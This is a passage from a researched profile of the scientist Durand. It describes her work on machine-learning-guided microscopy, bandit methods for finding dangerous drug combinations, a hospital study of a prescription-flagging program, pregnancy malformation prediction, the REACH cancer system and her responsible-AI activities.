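Rating many images is tiring, and experts disagree on the ratings. Durand and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to rate images and another to choose among the predicted trade-offs. The rating network was trained on 2,135 expert-scored images of actin. Its typical error on 534 new images was about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The second network was trained on choices that experts had made in earlier sessions.

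With both networks, the microscope improved its images without human help. An expert independently scored the images of preserved neurons, so the result for those images doesn't depend on the network's own scores. The actin network also worked for other proteins in preserved neurons, but for living cells the researchers first retrained it on images of each protein.

The networks reproduce the judgement of the people who trained them, including any bias about what makes a good image. They may need retraining for unfamiliar structures or new goals. The search also becomes harder as the number of settings grows, because a result at one combination reveals less about the others. The available software worked directly only with Abberior microscopes, though laboratories with other microscopes could write their own code to connect them.

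### Training in simulation

Kernel Thompson sampling learns from few images, so it can start from scratch on each sample. Full reinforcement learning usually needs far more practice, which would waste many biological samples. Bilodeau, Michaud-Gagnon and colleagues, including Durand and Lavoie-Cardinal, built a simulator where programs can practise instead, described in *Development of AI-assisted microscopy frameworks through realistic simulation with pySTED* (2024).

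The simulator, pySTED, calculates how the laser beams form an image and how the dye fades as they scan. A neural network supplies realistic structures based on real images. Researchers can use pySTED to make more training images or to compare methods on identical samples, which is difficult with living cells because no two are the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained reinforcement learning programs in pySTED, and the programs then worked on a real microscope without further tuning. Programs trained in simulation often fail on real equipment because they have adapted to the simulator's errors, so this is good evidence that pySTED reproduces the features that matter for the task. The programs may not work as well with dyes or samples that behave differently from the simulated ones. A 2026 review, *Advanced Imaging for Live-Cell Spatiotemporal Monitoring*, cites pySTED as a way to address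 the shortage of training data and the difficulty of reproducing results.

Durand also helped create GrowSpace, a simulator in which a program steers a growing plant by moving a light source. *GrowSpace* (Hitti, Del Verme and colleagues, 2021) presents the simulator as a benchmark that runs faster than experiments on real plants.

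## Health data, clinical tools and public statements

Durand's research on human patients has mostly used existing records from hospitals and public insurers. This is safer than letting an algorithm choose treatments, as the mouse study did, but the records only cover the treatments doctors prescribed and the information the databases stored.

### Searching for dangerous drug combinations

Durand co-wrote *Exploring polypharmacy with artificial intelligence* (Sirois, Khoury and colleagues, 2021), a research plan which reports that Canadians aged 65 and over receive an average of 6.9 classes of medication a year. Researchers usually define polypharmacy as taking five or more drugs at once. It can be the right treatment for someone with several chronic diseases, but some combinations raise the risk of hospitalisation or death. Prescribers' screening tools list risky drugs and pairs of drugs,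 so they miss dangers that arise only when three or more drugs interact.

Relative risk measures how dangerous a drug combination is. If 15% of people on a combination end up in hospital and 10% of everyone else do, the relative risk is 1.5. Calculating it for one combination means going through every row of a database that may have millions, so nobody can do it for every combination. A random sample of combinations wouldn't help much, because doctors mostly avoid harmful ones and the sample would contain few of them.

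*Neural Bandits for Data Mining* (2022) treats the choice of which drug combinations to check as a contextual bandit problem. Alexandre Larouche and Durand wrote it with Richard Khoury, a Laval computer scientist, and Caroline Sirois, who studies medication use in older people. Unlike most medical bandits, the program looks for the most dangerous combinations, so a higher risk counts as a higher reward.

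Their method, OptimNeuralTS, first calculates the relative risk of 10,000 combinations picked at random and trains a neural network to predict it. It then repeats three steps 20,000 times:

1. Start with 32 combinations and alter them over 16 rounds, keeping the changes that seem to raise the risk. The program compares combinations by Thompson sampling, using the network's predictions and their uncertainty.
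2. Find the combination in the database that differs from the winner by the fewest drugs, since the search may produce one that nobody has taken.
3. Calculate that combination's relative risk and add it to the training data.

The program retrains the network after every ten repeats and keeps the old versions. Keeping them helped because later versions sometimes missed dangerous combinations that earlier ones could detect. In the final search, the program flags a combination if at least one version's predicted relative risk is above 1.1 after subtracting three times the uncertainty. Larouche and colleagues set this strict rule because experts have to investigate every flag, and the researchers prioritised avoiding false alarms over finding every dangerous combination.

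They tested the method only on two simulated datasets, each with 100,000 combinations of 500 imaginary drugs. In one, most combinations protected against the health problem, which is closer to what the researchers expect in real records. In the other, most had a relative risk near 1, so many dangerous combinations were only just above the threshold. The table shows averages over 25 runs.

| Simulated dataset | Dangerous combinations | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
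|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly protective | 2,082 | 1,504 (72%) | 1 |
| Mostly neutral | 7,805 | 819 (10%) | 20 |

(The paper's text gives the two totals the other way round. This is almost certainly a slip, because 1,504 is 72% of 2,082, and 72% is the recovery rate in the paper's abstract.)

False alarms were rare in both datasets, which was the main aim. The share of dangerous combinations found depended heavily on how much they stood out, and it varied a lot between runs even in the easier dataset. In that dataset, the program had never calculated the risk of up to 39% of the flagged combinations, so the network had learned something general about which drugs were dangerous together.

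The program could learn about a drug combination from similar ones because of how the simulator assigned risk. Larouche and colleagues planted ten dangerous patterns in each dataset. If a combination shared drugs with the nearest pattern, its risk rose with its similarity to that pattern. If a real danger depends on one exact set of drugs, the program cannot infer it from similar combinations. The program also checked up to 30% of all combinations, which would be far too many in a real database with millions of them.

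In real records, people taking a particular drug combination may go to hospital more often because they were sicker to begin with, and the simulation left out age, sex and illness. Sirois and colleagues planned to address this with statistical methods for estimating causal effects, using data from Quebec's chronic disease surveillance system. Its medication data have covered more than 90% of the province's older population since 1996. OptimNeuralTS would identify suspect combinations for that kind of study.

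### A program that flags unusual prescriptions

Hospital pharmacists review each patient's list of active drugs, although most orders have no problems. Durand worked with a team at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal, to test whether a program could flag unusual orders for them. She was the only author from outside the hospital on Hogue, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (2020).

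The team trained the program on about a million profiles reconstructed from 2.8 million medication orders placed between 2005 and 2018. A neural network learned to compress each list of drugs into a short code and rebuild the list from it, without labels marking profiles as normal or abnormal. Common lists appear often in training, so the network rebuilds them well, and a badly rebuilt list is probably unusual. The model, adapted from a design called GANomaly, also compresses the rebuilt list and flags the profile if the two codes differ too much. Its input includes each drug and its form, such as tablet or syrup, but not the dose or how often the patient takes it.

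From April to August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated orders as typical or atypical before seeing the program's predictions. A profile counted as atypical if it contained at least one atypical order. The pharmacists then saw the prediction for the profile and recorded whether they agreed.

| What the pharmacists rated | Total | Flagged by the program | Rated atypical | Both | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
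| Individual orders | 12,471 | 470 | 631 | 166 | 0.30 |
| Profiles, before seeing the prediction | 1,356 | 396 | 261 | 195 | 0.59 |
| Profiles, after seeing the prediction | 1,356 | 396 | 301 | 263 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of atypical cases the program found, and a perfect score is 1.

Hogue and colleagues called the performance on orders poor. Of the flagged orders, 35% were atypical, compared with 5% of all orders. But a pharmacist who checked only flagged orders would miss 465 of the 631 atypical ones, or nearly three-quarters. The program found 75% of the atypical profiles, which the team considered satisfactory. Profiles are an easier test because the program can be right about a profile without identifying the order that makes it unusual.

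The rise from 0.59 to 0.75 may have occurred because the program drew attention to orders that the pharmacists had overlooked, or because the pharmacists deferred to it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group that reconsidered its ratings without seeing the predictions.

In focus groups with 15 of the pharmacists, nine preferred the predictions for individual orders, without knowing that these were less accurate. When a profile is flagged as unusual, the pharmacist still has to find out what is unusual about it. The pharmacists didn't trust the order predictions much but were happy to have them as a safety net. They also found the program useful for deciding which patients to look at first and for catching errors in a drug's dosage form.

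Hogue and colleagues advised against using the program alone, because an unusual prescription can be correct, for instance for a rare disease, and a common one can be bad practice. They suggested combining it with fixed rules about known problems. Some pharmacists may have rated orders by whether they were appropriate rather than whether they were usual, which could have lowered the scores. Obstetrics and gynaecology accounted for 57% of the orders, and the model had learned one hospital's prescribing patterns, so other hospitals would need to train their own. The study measured agreement with pharmacists, so a trial would be needed to find out whether the flags prevent medication errors.

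VentureBeat's *researchers find flaws in algorithm used to identify atypical medication orders* (2020) presented the result as a reminder of the dangers of unvetted medical AI. It said physicians used the program to screen patients, but pharmacists were evaluating it and had rated the orders before seeing its output. The article also suggested that unrepresentative data might have caused the poor results, but the training data came from the hospital where the study took place.

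### Predicting malformations in pregnancy

The clearest negative result among the health studies comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Traditional Pharmacoepidemiologic and Machine Learning Models* and concerns major congenital malformations (serious physical defects present at birth). Mila lists the study among Durand's publications, but her part in it is unconfirmed because the page leaves her name out of the author lists. The list also includes experiments on attention in rats that are probably by another researcher with the same name.

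The researchers used records of 213,744 pregnancies covered by Quebec's public drug insurance between 1998 and 2015. Major malformations occurred in 9.7%. The team compared two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and robust Poisson regression, with six machine learning methods, including random forests and a neural network. The models used information on the woman, her illnesses and her medications during the first trimester and the year before pregnancy.

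None of the models worked well. The best, logistic regression, had a ROC-AUC of 53.3%. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen affected pregnancy than to a randomly chosen unaffected one, so random guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression also identified the largest share of affected pregnancies, 41.5%. K-nearest neighbours was almost useless as a warning because it identified only 2.3% of affected pregnancies, although it was right about 97.9% of the unaffected ones.

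The most accurate model was right 52.3% of the time. Calling every pregnancy in the full cohort unaffected would be right 90% of the time, so the researchers probably tested the models on roughly equal numbers of affected and unaffected pregnancies. If so, based on the other figures, about 11% of the pregnancies flagged by logistic regression in the general population would be affected, barely more than the 9.7% among all pregnancies.

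The researchers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that machine learning predicts malformations better than traditional methods. The data covered more than 200,000 pregnancies, so a shortage of records is unlikely to explain the result. The available information may be of little use for predicting which pregnancies will be affected. The result doesn't show that the medications were safe, because a drug that greatly raises the risk but that few women take would hardly improve predictions across the whole population.

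Cristina Longo, who co-wrote the study, discussed another project in Falci's *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* (2026). She said that AI can help identify patients at higher risk but "can't tell us what the causes are". She also wanted richer data, including socioeconomic status, partly so that researchers could check whether their models were fair.

### Cancer symptoms and the REACH system

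Cancer and its treatment can cause pain, fatigue and other physical problems that clinics often overlook. REACH is a web-based system that asks patients about such problems during and after treatment and directs them to help. Durand is one of 15 authors of *Use of an Integrated Knowledge Translation Approach* (Lopez, Neil-Sztramko et al., 2025), a paper about the development of REACH.

Patients using REACH answer questions suited to their type of cancer and stage of treatment, on any electronic device. Depending on their answers, REACH suggests educational material, community programmes, or contacting the cancer team for further assessment and possible referral to rehabilitation. It saves these suggestions in a personal library and updates them after each assessment. Four Canadian cancer centres use it for lymphoma and for breast, colorectal, and head and neck cancers, according to *Implementation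 of an Electronic Prospective Surveillance System for Cancer Rehabilitation* (Lopez, Neil-Sztramko and colleagues, 2024).

Five working groups developed REACH. The machine learning group used past patient data to explore how often the system should ask patients for an assessment. Frequent questionnaires burden patients, but long gaps could let a problem get worse unnoticed. The other groups chose the symptoms and the advice, planned how to introduce the system into clinics, designed the interface with patients, and built the software.

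Lopez and colleagues describe the machine learning work as exploratory, and the advice in REACH is based on patients' answers. The use of REACH in four centres therefore shows that clinics can adopt such a system, but not that a predictive model helps patients. The team is still evaluating how well the rollout has gone.

Mila also lists *Interpret Your Care*, a study with Jennifer Jones, last author on the REACH paper. It used data from 20,163 cancer patients to predict pain and tiredness after diagnosis. The model combined many decision trees, which made it possible to see which information affected a prediction. A symptom's previous level was a key predictor. Assuming no change might therefore predict symptoms fairly well, and a more complex model would be worth using only if it predicted them better.

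### Drug discovery

Durand's group is also working on drug discovery. Her master's student Bruno Joyal uses generative AI to design DNA-encoded libraries, according to the programme of a student conference held by IVADO (2025). Each compound in such a library carries a short piece of DNA that works like a barcode, so chemists can test a huge collection together and still identify the promising compounds. Joyal aims to make the libraries more diverse and more likely to contain useful drugs. The programme describes this as current research and gives no results.

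### Responsible use

Durand's fullest published discussion of responsible AI is in the 2021 polypharmacy plan, which she co-wrote with 15 others, including specialists in law and public health. Sirois and colleagues warned that Quebec's older population is mainly white and well-off, and that a neural network could learn from decisions that benefit this group at the expense of others. They also thought it wrong to expect patients to trust their health to a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, and planned to look for ways to make the models easier to explain.

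Under the plan, a separate law and ethics team would act as an internal ethics committee and watch for the risks of stigmatising already disadvantaged groups, identifying individuals in supposedly anonymous data, and leaving some groups out of the analysis. The researchers also intended to interview 30 people and hold five focus groups on whether the resulting measures of prescription quality were socially acceptable.

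Two years earlier, on 5 June 2019, Durand had given a talk called "AI for Health: Bias Alert" at a summer school on bias and discrimination that Mila ran in Montreal with IVADO (2019). The school dealt mainly with bias related to gender, race and socioeconomic status. Its programme has no summary of her talk, so her specific arguments and recommendations are unclear.

More recently, Durand has helped organise workshops on when reinforcement learning is suitable outside simulations. She and Vincent Mai of the power company Hydro-Québec were among the five organisers of the *Workshop on Practical Insights into RL for Real Systems*, held at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton. The organisers pointed out that established methods already run systems such as power grids and supply chains, and asked when reinforcement learning would be the right choice. They also wanted participants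 to discuss how to test a program before deployment, make sure it meets the application's requirements, and communicate with the people who run the system.

Durand is also organising a workshop, *Reinforcement Learning for Experimental Sciences*, with Maillard and four others. It is scheduled for 12 December 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop is about the gap between simulation and reality, which she and her colleagues faced when they moved programs from pySTED to a real microscope.

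Durand appears to have made no public statement on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it.
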